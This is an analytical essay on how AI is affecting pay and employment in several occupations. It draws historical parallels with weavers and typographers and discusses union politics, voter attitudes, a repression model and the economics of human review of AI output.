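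Results from eleven more markets suggest that construction design, the comparison market, may have been shrinking. Photographers' jobs rose by 24% relative to construction designers' jobs, the largest increase in any market, and their earnings rose by 177%. Qiao and colleagues attribute gains like these to the work's need for creativity and human contact. But ChatGPT could do little for a photographer, and interest rates were rising, which tends to discourage building. If construction design was shrinking, web developers gained less than the table shows and translators lost more.

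*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes another freelance study, which compared exposed work with manual-intensive jobs and found that demand fell by 30% for writing and by 21% for software and web development. The loss for text work therefore looks solid, while the gain for web developers may depend on the choice of comparison group.

Translators with an above-average record on the platform lost about 14% of their jobs, compared with 4% for the rest. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* describes a similar result on Upwork, where freelancers in text work exposed to AI lost 2% of their contracts and 5% of their earnings within six to eight months, and those with better records lost more. The researchers suggest that AI lets cheaper freelancers produce work nearly as good as that of the best. In Autor and Thompson's terms, AI had automated some of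 the expert tasks.

### A turning point for each occupation

Qiao and colleagues explain the opposite results for translators and developers with a model in which AI can do a share *a* of the work in an occupation. AI lowers a freelancer's cost of doing a job from c to (1 − a)c. It also lets some clients manage without a freelancer, which reduces S, the most that any client would pay. If n freelancers compete, and b measures how quickly the price falls as they offer more work, then

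jobs per freelancer = [S(a) − (1 − a)c] ÷ [b(n + 1)]

Suppose c is 8 and S is 10 − 10a². Each freelancer's workload peaks at 80% above its starting level when AI can do 40% of the work, and by then her profit has more than tripled. After that, clients leave faster than costs fall. Her workload returns to its starting level when AI can do 80% of the work and reaches zero at 100%. The decline happens because customers no longer need the worker, as with bank tellers and banking apps.

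The model has a turning point because Qiao and colleagues assume that clients leave slowly while AI is weak and quickly once it is strong. They acknowledge that the model cannot predict where the turning point lies in any occupation.

Researchers looked for turning points using the release of GPT-4, which replaced GPT-3.5 as OpenAI's best model on 14 March 2023. Translation, writing and language tutoring lost work after the release of each model. Six markets, including web development, gained work or held steady. Four others gained work after GPT-3.5 was released but lost work after GPT-4 was released.

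| Market | Change in jobs after GPT-3.5 | Further change after GPT-4 | Total change since before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information security | +11.2% | −6.2% | +4.3% |
| Financial planning | +10.5% | −3.1% | +7.0% |
| Online community management | +11.6% | −2.3% | +9.1% |
| Contract law | +13.4% | −0.5% | +12.9% |

These four markets are weak examples of reversal, since all of them still had more work, relative to construction design, than before ChatGPT. Only the first two declines are significant even at the 10% level, and chance alone would produce about one such result among thirteen markets. None of the four had a significant fall in earnings after GPT-4.

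Qiao and colleagues put more weight on the finding that no market lost work after the first release and then gained it after the second. This is consistent with their model, which implies that an occupation past its turning point cannot recover as AI improves. But only three markets lost work after the first release, so this is a weak test.

### Translators

By 2026, machines were doing much of China's translation work. Fan Wenyang (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* ("Is AI taking translators' livelihoods?"), reports figures from an industry survey that Peng Tianyang, head of a Beijing translation school, presented in June. Machines alone produce nearly 30% of translation companies' work, and about another 40% is machine drafts that people edit.

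The industry's output fell in 2025, while the number of people working in it grew by 0.9% a year, to about 6.9 million. Less revenue for slightly more people suggests that average earnings fell. Peng warns that the output figure leaves out technology companies that sell AI translation, but translators probably receive little of that revenue.

Interviews with four translators in Huxiu's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), a Chinese article on how translators are coping with AI, give some idea of how prices have changed. Written translation used to bring 350–500 yuan per thousand characters and now usually brings 150–200 or less, although the higher rate was for high-end work. Agencies increasingly pay people to correct machine drafts, at a lower rate than for a full translation.

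Beginning translators have the most trouble. They used to learn on simple, low-paid jobs, which now pay as little as 30–40 yuan per thousand characters, while clients with better work want translators with years of experience. This seems to conflict with the platform studies, in which experienced people lost more. Experience may be worth little for ordinary documents but a great deal for work that is confidential or done live in front of doctors.

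One interviewee, who runs a medical translation company, can now charge direct clients up to 8,000 yuan for a day of high-end interpreting, compared with a day rate of 3,500 in 2017. That looks like the raise a bottleneck task can bring, but it is one person's experience, and the two rates may not be for comparable work. The pandemic, which stopped most conferences, and foreign companies' retreat from China also contributed to the industry's decline, according to the article.

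Workers who keep the tasks AI has not taken over do not necessarily get better jobs. In *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI*, Gabriel Thompson (2026) reports that interpreters at the American company LanguageLine Solutions complain of heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout. An employer can use the time AI frees to give each interpreter more difficult calls without raising her pay.

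### Software developers

*What is really happening to jobs?*, a mid-2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites an experiment in which an AI coding assistant helped developers finish tasks 56% faster. Another study found gains of 10–30%, depending on the firm.

Overall employment in occupations that involve a lot of coding is still growing, though more slowly than before. Over the year to July 2026, online job postings for developers grew faster than postings for other occupations. This would fit Bessen's account of an industry whose demand is still elastic, but not every posting leads to a hire, and AI may encourage employers to post jobs they are in no hurry to fill.

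SIEPR's payroll charts show that employment of early-career developers has fallen markedly since ChatGPT's release, while employment of older developers has held steady or grown. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that unemployment is now higher among young technology workers than among technology workers as a whole.

A senior developer may therefore be in the same position as the early weavers, with cheap code instead of cheap yarn, but evidence that she earns more is missing. The payroll study behind these charts finds that firms have adjusted to AI by changing how many people they employ rather than their base salaries. Base salary excludes bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a senior developer's income.

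The tasks left to developers are also changing. Qiao and colleagues wrote that in web development, ChatGPT mostly checked code, found functions and referenced basic modules, while people planned, designed and completed the project. That description fits the tools of 2023. AI can now complete some whole freelance projects to a professional standard, so a developer's remaining work is increasingly to decide what to build and whether the result is good enough.

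### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that AI would displace radiologists has not come true so far. Radiologists earned an average salary of $571,000 in 2025, and demand for them is growing fast, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*.

It is less clear that AI raised radiologists' pay. The focus effect requires machines to free some of the worker's time, and in radiology they often don't. Curtis Langlotz, who directs a Stanford centre for AI in medical imaging, explains in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that tools for detecting and prioritising problems can slow radiologists down, because someone has to check everything the software flags and decide which findings are real.

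A shortage of radiologists is a simpler explanation for their pay. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) summarises a commercial report which found that the shortage is leading hospitals to buy AI to process more scans rather than to replace radiologists. The report also found that payment rules determine which AI tools are widely used, so the pace of automation depends on more than technical ability.

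Reports of shortages sometimes mix up two occupations. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) uses a shortfall of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area to argue that Hinton's forecast was wrong. Technologists operate the scanners, but the forecast was about radiologists, the doctors who interpret the images. Software that reads more scans could increase demand for technologists even if it reduced demand for radiologists.

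Breast imaging may be the first part of radiology where pay starts to fall. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026), the radiologist Wendie Berg warns of the combined effect of AI that works without a radiologist and a recent change in how employers pay. Most breast radiologists' pay now depends on relative value units, a measure of how much work a doctor does. If AI read some mammograms alone, fewer would count towards radiologists' pay. Berg does not report that pay has fallen.

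### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence on the wider economy comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time American employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could affect.

They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three, up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable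 gap.

The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mostly use AI to help with their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This employment pattern is what complementarity would predict, but it doesn't show that pay has risen.

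Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and there are several other possible causes:

- **Interest rates.** The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. SIEPR cites two papers which find that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall in between.
- **Pandemic hiring.** Technology firms in particular hired heavily during the pandemic and may have been correcting for it since.
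- **Remote work.** Beginners learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, so firms that work remotely have more reason to hire experienced people.
- **Education.** The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues take account of how much education each occupation requires. That could point to another cause, or it could be the way AI works, since language models are good at what people learn from books.

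Interest rates probably explain more of the early decline than the recent one. With extra controls for other causes, the fall in young people's employment becomes notable only in 2024, when AI had become much more capable. The gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations. But the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, so 19% may be too high for the country as a whole.

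Young people who miss out on exposed jobs are not necessarily unemployed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The result was the same when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Young people could be getting fewer exposed jobs without unemployment rising if graduates are taking other work, as young women did when telephone exchanges stopped hiring operators. Unemployment figures don't show whether that other work pays as well.

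### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Lichtenberg points out that the count excludes hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Reduced hiring accounts for most of the gap in the payroll data, so the count leaves out the main way AI seems to be affecting employment.

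The count of layoffs attributed to AI can also be too high, because companies can blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. SIEPR suggests that some firms are cutting staff to free cash for AI investment, or because they hired too many people during the pandemic. Workers laid off to fund AI investment lose their jobs because of AI, even though it does none of their work.

Monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI vary too much to show a steady advance of automation. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted a record 38,579 announced cuts citing AI in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but only 1,265 in October. Market and economic conditions have since become the most common reason companies give for job cuts in 2026.

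Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend. These jobs do not make up for AI-related layoffs, because few marketing staff can retrain as electricians and the work ends when the buildings are finished. For now, though, building data centres may be raising demand for some workers more than using AI lowers it for others.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers aged 35 and over fare worst after AI-related layoffs, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer. So AI may deprive younger workers of their first openings and older workers of more of what they already have, much as dial telephones did.

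A calm labour market also may not mean that AI's effect on jobs will be small. The Goldman economist Joseph Briggs finds that companies have tended to delay automation layoffs until recessions (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If they do so again, the job losses from AI will come late and all at once, and economists will struggle to separate them from those caused by the downturn.

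### How much work still needs a person

Employment data lag behind what AI can do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark that measures this more directly. AI agents attempt real freelance projects that clients paid for, and evaluators judge whether the results are at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

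AI's success rate on whole projects can rise much faster than its success rate on each step, because one failed step can ruin a project. This is the idea behind Kremer's O-ring theory. Suppose a project has ten steps, all of which must succeed. To complete 2.5% of such projects, AI must get each step right 69% of the time. To complete 41.3%, it must get each step right about 92% of the time, and at 97% it would complete 74% of projects. A freelancer who sees AI improve slightly at each part of her work could therefore be surprised by how soon it can do all of it.

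Someone still has to describe each project to the AI, judge the result and deal with the majority of projects that fail. The index therefore does not show that clients have stopped hiring people for 41% of projects.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and reported the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Epoch graded their work by hand against that standard, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% while Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

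On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which makes them poor judges of when a task is finished. An employee who can do what the models can't may be worth more than before, because the other 82% of the work now costs little. But Epoch's standard is high, and many clients will accept lower quality for a much lower price, as they already do for ordinary translation.

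### Which occupations fit the pattern

Written translation comes closest to a case where AI first raised pay and then lowered it. Work and earnings fell on freelance platforms, and Chinese translators report much lower rates. But the better pay they remember came from foreign trade, so AI seems to have lowered their pay without raising it first. AI may now be raising pay for specialist interpreting, though the only evidence is one company's prices.

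Radiologists' pay is high while AI does part of their work, which loosely fits the first half of the pattern. But a shortage of radiologists explains the high pay at least as well as complementarity does, and there is no sign yet of a fall in pay.

It is not yet clear how AI has affected software developers' pay. The gain for freelance web developers in 2023 may come from a poor comparison group, and the payroll data show fewer openings for beginners but no increase in base pay for experienced developers. A clear test would follow the total pay, including bonuses and shares, of people who were already developers in 2022. If their pay rose while firms hired almost no beginners, their situation would be much like that of weavers in the 1790s, except that the raise would not be ended by newcomers entering the occupation.

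## How the order of automation affects political support for AI

In 1795, a handloom weaver had little reason to object to spinning machines, because cheap yarn had raised his pay. By the time a power loom could do his work, he earned far less and had little bargaining power. If AI takes over tasks in a similar order, workers who gain from it at first may support it or stay quiet, and object only when their own tasks are next. By then their employers may need them less, so threats to strike or leave would be less effective.

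This argument holds only if partial automation raises workers' pay, workers expect the gain to last, and their expectations affect how they vote, bargain or protest. A well-paid worker who expects a machine to replace her next year may object early, while one who has already lost her job may be unable to get anyone to listen.

### From the spinning riots to Peterloo

Crowds in Lancashire wrecked spinning machines in 1779, but not every spinner objected to machinery itself. Some complained to a parliamentary committee that the larger patent machines mostly belonged to the rich, while the poor owned the small jennies. According to the Hammonds, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, workers made no further attempts to stop spinning machinery after the riots because displaced spinners soon found other work.

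The weavers who gained had good reason to stay quiet, but the silence of the many hand spinners who found no comparable work is harder to interpret. They had worked in separate homes and could not vote, so Parliament would have heard very little from them even if they were desperate.

Weavers' protests grew as their pay fell, and peaked in 1818 and 1819. When Parliament did not act on their complaints about wages, weavers increasingly demanded wider representation there. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832. In August 1819, perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to support political reform, and the authorities broke up the meeting by force in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

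The timing supports only part of the argument. Weavers protested most after they had lost much of their bargaining power, as the argument predicts, but by then newcomers to the trade had probably done more than power looms to lower pay. Acemoglu and Johnson note that the anger was mostly about earnings, not the number of jobs. So the weavers seem to have been reacting more to the pay they had already lost than to the power looms they expected.

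### Ricardo changes his mind

The economist David Ricardo did not mention any harm from machinery in the first edition of his *Principles* (1817). That year the writer John Barton told him that machines could reduce the demand for labour. Ricardo replied that no new machinery "entirely supersedes the use of the labour of man". In other words, he assumed that automation would always be partial.

David Ricardo entered Parliament in 1819 and still defended machinery there, but in his first speech he called inadequate wages one of two great evils that needed a remedy. He also sat on a committee on poor relief, where he would have learned how many workers could not earn a living. In 1821 he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of the *Principles* and announced that his opinion of machinery had changed considerably. He wrote in a letter that year that if machines could do all the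 work people did, there would be no demand for labour.

Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed Ricardo's mind, but they infer this from timing, and nobody has found a document in which he gives it as his reason. The new chapter also resembles Barton's argument. Acemoglu and Johnson discount Barton's influence because Ricardo had rejected the argument in 1817, but people sometimes accept an argument years after rejecting it, and the weavers' troubles may have made this one more convincing. Other historians see less of a reversal because they think Ricardo still expected higher productivity to increase saving and eventually the demand for labour.

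The reason for his early confidence is clearer. The Hammonds wrote that many economists had seen displaced spinners find work in weaving and concluded that machinery would be just as painless everywhere else.

### Typographers and industrial unions

Weavers could not legally form unions. Parker (2022), in *Adapt or Resist?*, compares American unions that could fight automation, only some of which did. He argues that whether a union fights automation depends on how many different occupations it represents.

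In a craft union, all members do the same kind of work, so a machine that can do it threatens them all. An industrial union represents many occupations in one industry, so a machine usually threatens only some of its members, while the others may gain from a more profitable employer. Accepting the machine is also less risky for an industrial union's leaders, because the members harmed by the machine will probably leave the industry and stop voting in union elections.

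Parker's first case is the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, and its industrial unions between 1954 and 1969. The federation's president, George Meany, wrote in 1956 that labour "welcomes these technological changes". Congress held nine days of hearings on automation in 1955, and no witness, including those from the unions, opposed it. The federation asked for retraining, severance pay and early retirement, and for jobs to be cut only as people left.

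The second case is Local 6 of the International Typographical Union, whose members set the type for New York's newspapers. After the Second World War, they faced typesetting machines that ran on punched tape. A newspaper could buy the tape ready-made from a news agency, so its own typographers didn't need to set those stories. The union's contracts kept such machines out of the city's daily papers until 1955, when about 3,000 were running elsewhere in the country.

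After that, the union made the machines too expensive to be worth using. Rules agreed in 1961 required newspapers to train twice as many operators as they needed, on a 70-week course at full union pay. A strike that began in December 1962 shut down the city's daily papers for 114 days, and in 1965 the union won a veto over new automated equipment.

Members' votes show what they were willing to accept.

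| Year | Proposal | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Contract allowing some new machines, first vote | 40% |
| 1961 | Contract allowing some new machines, second vote | 52% |
| 1962 | Permission to strike | 98% |
| 1963 | Contract allowing some ready-made tape, first vote | 49% |
| 1963 | Contract allowing some ready-made tape, second vote | 59% |
| 1965 | Contract with a veto over automation | 94% |
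| 1974 | Unrestricted automation with jobs guaranteed for life | 96% |

The 1974 vote suggests that most typographers objected to losing their income rather than to the machines. They also fought long before they had lost it. Expected pay mattered more to them than current pay, and their union was strong enough to act on their expectations.

The typographers' power depended on being a bottleneck, because no newspaper could appear without them. In 1974 the *Daily News* set its pages on new machines run by people outside the union. The other newspaper unions did not respect the typographers' picket line, and Local 6 settled after 16 days. Even in this weaker position, it won lifetime jobs for its members and early-retirement bonuses of up to $15,000. But the guarantee protected only existing workers. With no new jobs for typographers, the local slowly shrank, and the international union disbanded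 in 1986.

Resistance also had drawbacks. The *Long Island Star-Journal* argued that it would go out of business unless it could automate. The union refused and went on strike in 1968, and the paper closed for good.

Two cases are too few to establish why unions differ. Parker acknowledges that industrial unions also tend to be larger and to have less skilled members. He has no direct evidence that members put pressure on the AFL-CIO's leaders. A national federation can also welcome automation in a pamphlet more easily than a local union can accept it when its own members' jobs are at stake.

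### Where unions stand on AI

The AFL-CIO is much less welcoming now. Before the 2026 midterm elections, its president, Liz Shuler, called AI the greatest threat to jobs in a very long time, and President Trump disagreed, according to the Swedish analysis *Trump och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet* (Arbetsvärlden, 2026). Parker's theory can explain the change if AI threatens most occupations at once. A mixed union's reason for accepting a machine that replaces a few of its members doesn't apply when the machine may replace most of them.

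Hsu and Martin (2026) report in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* that the building trades unions are already benefiting from the data centre boom, while some other unions are concentrating on protections for workers. Mills Rodrigo (2026) finds in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that many unions see reasons to back the AI industry despite predictions of large job losses.

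This division is roughly what we would expect if workers support a technology while they earn money from it. But electricians who wire data centres gain because AI companies need buildings, not because AI does part of their job. The building trades therefore show that pay can influence a union's politics, but they don't show that partial automation raises pay.

*The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reports that some union leaders who embrace AI face opposition from ordinary workers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, part of a series with the AFL-CIO's technology institute, argues that workers need "countervailing power" as employers introduce AI. The typographers won their veto while newspapers still could not print without them, which suggests that workers should seek this power early.

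### What workers expect

Americans seem to worry about AI far more than their experience so far suggests. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a poll of 1,250 employed adults covering 2023 to 2026. About 3% had lost a job because of AI, 6% had moved into a role that AI created, and 9% had received a promotion linked to it. The 3% figure is probably too low because the poll leaves out anyone who lost a job and has not found another.

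In a Gallup survey reported in Saad (2026), *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year. *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (TechSpot, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which 71% of Americans said AI would lead to fewer jobs. The two questions differ, but the gap suggests that many people expect AI to replace other people rather than them.

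General worry about jobs is rising too. In *Concern about finding a job is spiking*, Brown and Rothschild (2026) report an early autumn survey of 5,062 adults and suggest that fear of AI may be weakening Americans' confidence before AI takes many jobs.

*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (Lall 2026), a study of Western Europe, starts from the observation that people whose work is highly exposed to AI tend to expect better earnings and job prospects. It argues that if these workers expect AI to raise their income without putting their jobs at much greater risk, they should feel less need for government to redistribute income.

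Lall tests this with observational data and an experiment. People in more exposed occupations are more likely to support the mainstream right and less likely to support redistribution, left-wing parties or the populist right, which increasingly favours welfare spending. These results are some of the best evidence that expected gains from partial automation can influence politics, but opposing redistribution is not the same as supporting AI. Exposed occupations also tend to be well paid, and well-paid people have other reasons to oppose redistribution.

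Two other studies complicate the result. A study of 26 European countries, *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?*, finds that workers more exposed to AI are more likely to support radical right parties. Its data come from European Social Survey rounds that ended before ChatGPT's release, so few of these workers could have formed views about today's AI from using it. For *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*, Green, Grant and colleagues (2025) asked workers in Britain whether they expected to gain or lose from AI. About 10% expected to gain and 24% expected to lose, but the two groups supported redistribution to a similar degree. If expected pay drove these preferences as Lall describes, the groups should have differed.

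Evidence from actual votes gives yet another result. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) compared American counties in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections, using the number of AI-related vacancies in each county relative to its unemployed workers. An increase of one standard deviation in this ratio raised the Democratic share of the vote by 3.4 percentage points.

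Antoniades and colleagues give two reasons: moderate voters rewarded the party in office for a good local economy, and AI jobs attracted educated people who already leaned left. Only the first involves anyone changing their vote because of AI's economic effects. The increase corresponds to a rise of only about 0.1% in the share of vacancies that involve AI, which seems too small to move so many votes. Although they control for several other causes, AI vacancies may partly mark places that were changing anyway.

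### Party, country and the meaning of work

People also form opinions about AI for reasons that have little to do with their own pay. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro, Alvarez and two co-authors surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who would win and lose from AI. They asked about prices, product quality and jobs, and whether AI would complement workers' skills or replace them. They then grouped respondents statistically by their pattern of answers.

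*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro 2026) describes four groups. Complementers expect AI to help workers, Substituters expect it to replace them, Skeptics doubt that it will have the effects people predict, and Uncertains don't know. Substituters are more likely to favour taxes on automation, strict regulation of AI and limits on immigration. Borwein and colleagues find that people who see AI as a threat prefer policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt.

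These beliefs also match existing party divisions. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) suggests that voters may adopt the views of leaders they already support. If so, the order in which AI reaches their jobs may matter less than what their party says about it. The survey cannot show whether the beliefs or the party support came first, and it dates from November 2023, when most people had little experience of AI at work.

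Opinion also varies by country. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports a nine-country survey in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% in continental Europe. It says opinion divides more by geography than by ideology. The same AI systems are available in all nine countries, so differences in their effects on jobs probably don't explain all of this gap.

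Some people would object to losing their work even if they lost no income. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs also works. One worker in five said they would stay in their job even if offered a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary to leave. When workers expected AI to harm their industry, their belief that the political system is rigged rose more steeply if they valued their job for its purpose, companionship or status than if they worked mainly for the money.

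Jacobs's survey also found that workers who thought AI was more likely to automate their job would accept less income in exchange for leaving it, by 2 to 4 percentage points of salary for each standard deviation of perceived threat. Workers may therefore bargain for less even before automation arrives, although Jacobs points out that pessimistic people might both expect automation and ask for less.

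Fear of AI does not reliably lead to political action, and frightened workers may be as inactive as content ones. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* describes research from Vienna and Munich, which found that the more people think AI destroys jobs, the less satisfied they are with democracy and the less they take part in debates about future technology. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and concludes that turning AI into a political issue makes it less able to mobilise voters.

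### Early calm and later warnings

The early stage of automation can also mislead governments. Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs*, an essay on AI policy, that people who expect ordinary automation may be right at first and those who expect mass displacement may be right later.

In Leicht's first phase, AI does some tasks better than people, but people still have to manage it and do the rest. Some workers lose their jobs, but cheaper services increase demand and new kinds of work appear. The second phase begins when AI agents can do all the work without people in so many fields that displaced workers have nowhere to go. Leicht guesses that the phases will be about five years apart, partly because AI has trouble with physical work and partly because political opposition will slow its spread.

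During the first phase of automation, people who warned of mass displacement will seem to have been wrong. Politicians will remember who seemed to be right, so they will give the warnings the least weight just when governments need to prepare. Ricardo and his contemporaries were similarly too reassured by the spinning machines, and Vice President Vance has already cited bank tellers to argue that technology need not destroy jobs.

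Leicht therefore advises people with these fears to say from the start that the early years will probably look normal. He also wants them to support ordinary measures such as wage insurance, because mishandling the first phase could make politics too angry and divided for governments to deal with the second.

Such a warning is weak because no period of calm, however long, can refute it. Leicht recognises this and asks for better evidence, including more detailed government statistics and a duty on AI companies to disclose how customers use their models to automate work. He complains that Anthropic's published data left out much of the business use where automation is most likely. A warning would be easier to test if it named a measure in advance, such as the share of whole projects AI can finish without a person.

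The polls also suggest that a period with few job losses may not reassure everyone, though governments may still become complacent. American workers' fear of losing their jobs to technology has risen sharply, even though few report having lost one to AI.

### Why a government might choose repression

A government that expects unrest can slow automation, share the gains or suppress opposition. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models this choice for a government that acts only for the owners of capital.

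Workers in the model can revolt and seize the income from capital, but they succeed only if enough of them join. Each has a rough idea of how strong the government is and must guess what the others will do. A worker who revolts gives up her wage and bears other costs whether or not the revolt succeeds. Her reward for success grows with the income that capital earns per worker. With these payoffs, a revolt succeeds if the share of potential rebels needed to overthrow the government is no higher than

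1 − (wage + other costs of revolting) ÷ reward for success

If the wage is 2, the other costs of joining a revolt are 1 and the reward is 6, workers can overthrow a government that falls when half of them join. If automation cuts the wage to 1 and raises the reward to 8, they can overthrow one that falls only when three-quarters join. The highest such share can increase even when pay rises. If the wage rises from 2 to 3 and the reward doubles to 12, it increases from a half to two-thirds, because capital's income has grown faster than pay.

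In Korinek and Suh's worked example, capital earns about a fifth as much as labour at the turning point, when machines can do 82% of tasks. When they can do 88%, capital earns more than twice as much as labour. If workers compare their pay with the income they could seize, the threat of revolt would stay low through most of the rise in wages and then grow quickly.

Individual firms ignore how their own automation affects the risk of revolt, so they automate more than capital owners as a group would like. The government can limit automation, or it can use taxes to fund public services that workers would lose if they revolted. But the more firms automate, the more the government must spend on these services to prevent a revolt. It can also repress workers, which costs a fixed share of output however much firms automate.

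As capital accumulates, repression therefore becomes cheaper than redistribution, and a government that chooses repression can allow still more automation. Acemoglu and colleagues find that such a government may redistribute at first and switch to repression later. It keeps redistributing only if the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. In a version of the model that starts with democracy, growing automation eventually leads capital owners to support a coup.

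There are historical examples of all three responses. Queen Elizabeth I refused to support William Lee's knitting machine because it would deprive her subjects of work. American authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate miners, while the Mexican state repressed miners who feared that machines would displace them. These cases show that governments have had to choose among these responses, but not that automation generally pushes them towards repression.

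Britain after Peterloo is a difficult case for the model. The authorities had already used force and machinery kept spreading, yet over the following century Britain extended the vote and gave unions more power. Repression may have been too costly or the threat of revolt too weak, but the model can't be used to predict which countries will do the same.

The model also leaves out strikes. Its workers can revolt, but too few can revolt at once for their absence to affect production. Until 1974, the typographers could stop the newspapers by refusing to work, so they had no need to revolt.

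## Human oversight as the remaining task

New York's typographers won a veto over new machines because newspapers could not be published without the typographers' work. People who check AI's work may gain similar bargaining power. AI can draft a contract or write a program in minutes, but someone may still have to read it, approve it and answer for its mistakes. If customers refuse output that no person has checked, human oversight becomes the bottleneck task.

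### What a reviewer is worth

A reviewer clears 10 items a day, and each item sells for $100 once she has approved it. If an item costs $80 to produce, her day's work leaves the firm with $200, which is the most it could pay her. If AI cuts the production cost to $5, the most it could pay rises to $950.

As with the weavers in the mill, this is a ceiling on her pay, and she gets close to it only if she is hard to replace. New reviewers can lower the ceiling by increasing output, which pushes down the price of an item. If the price falls to $60, the ceiling drops to $550. If almost anyone can do the job, pay will fall towards what reviewers could earn elsewhere, however high the ceiling is.

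Machine checking lowers pay more directly. If software can check an item just as well for $3, no firm will pay a person more than $30 a day to check ten of them.

Firms can also check fewer items. A firm that sells 1,000 items a day needs 100 reviewers to check them all, but only 20 to check one item in five. If customers accept this, each reviewer supports 50 sales a day and is worth up to $4,750 a day. But the firm no longer needs the other 80, who would do the job for less. All 100 would keep their jobs only if the firm could sell five times as much.

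If customers will buy unchecked items, a check is worth only the losses it prevents. The figures in the table are for a reviewer who catches every fault.

| Faulty items | Loss from each fault that gets through | Most a firm would pay a reviewer per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $200 | $200 |
| 1 in 100 | $200 | $20 |
| 1 in 100 | $5,000 | $500 |

More reliable AI therefore makes a reviewer less valuable, unless firms use it for work where mistakes cost more.

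### When doing gets cheaper faster than checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the main limit on what the economy gains from AI will be people's capacity to check its work. They compare two costs for every task. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate. The cost of checking it depends on people:

cost to check = reviewer's wage × time until mistakes show ÷ reviewer's experience

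A compiler can reveal a programming error in milliseconds, but a bad investment in a new company may take years to show. Experience helps because an expert can often spot a problem before it does any damage, but experts also charge more. If an expert works twice as fast as a novice for three times the hourly pay, each check costs 50% more.

The formula counts the reviewer's wage for the whole wait, although she can do other work in the meantime. Catalini and colleagues justify this by saying she remains responsible for the result until it is known to be right or wrong. A fee for carrying that risk would be a more natural measure, and it could be much smaller than years of salary.

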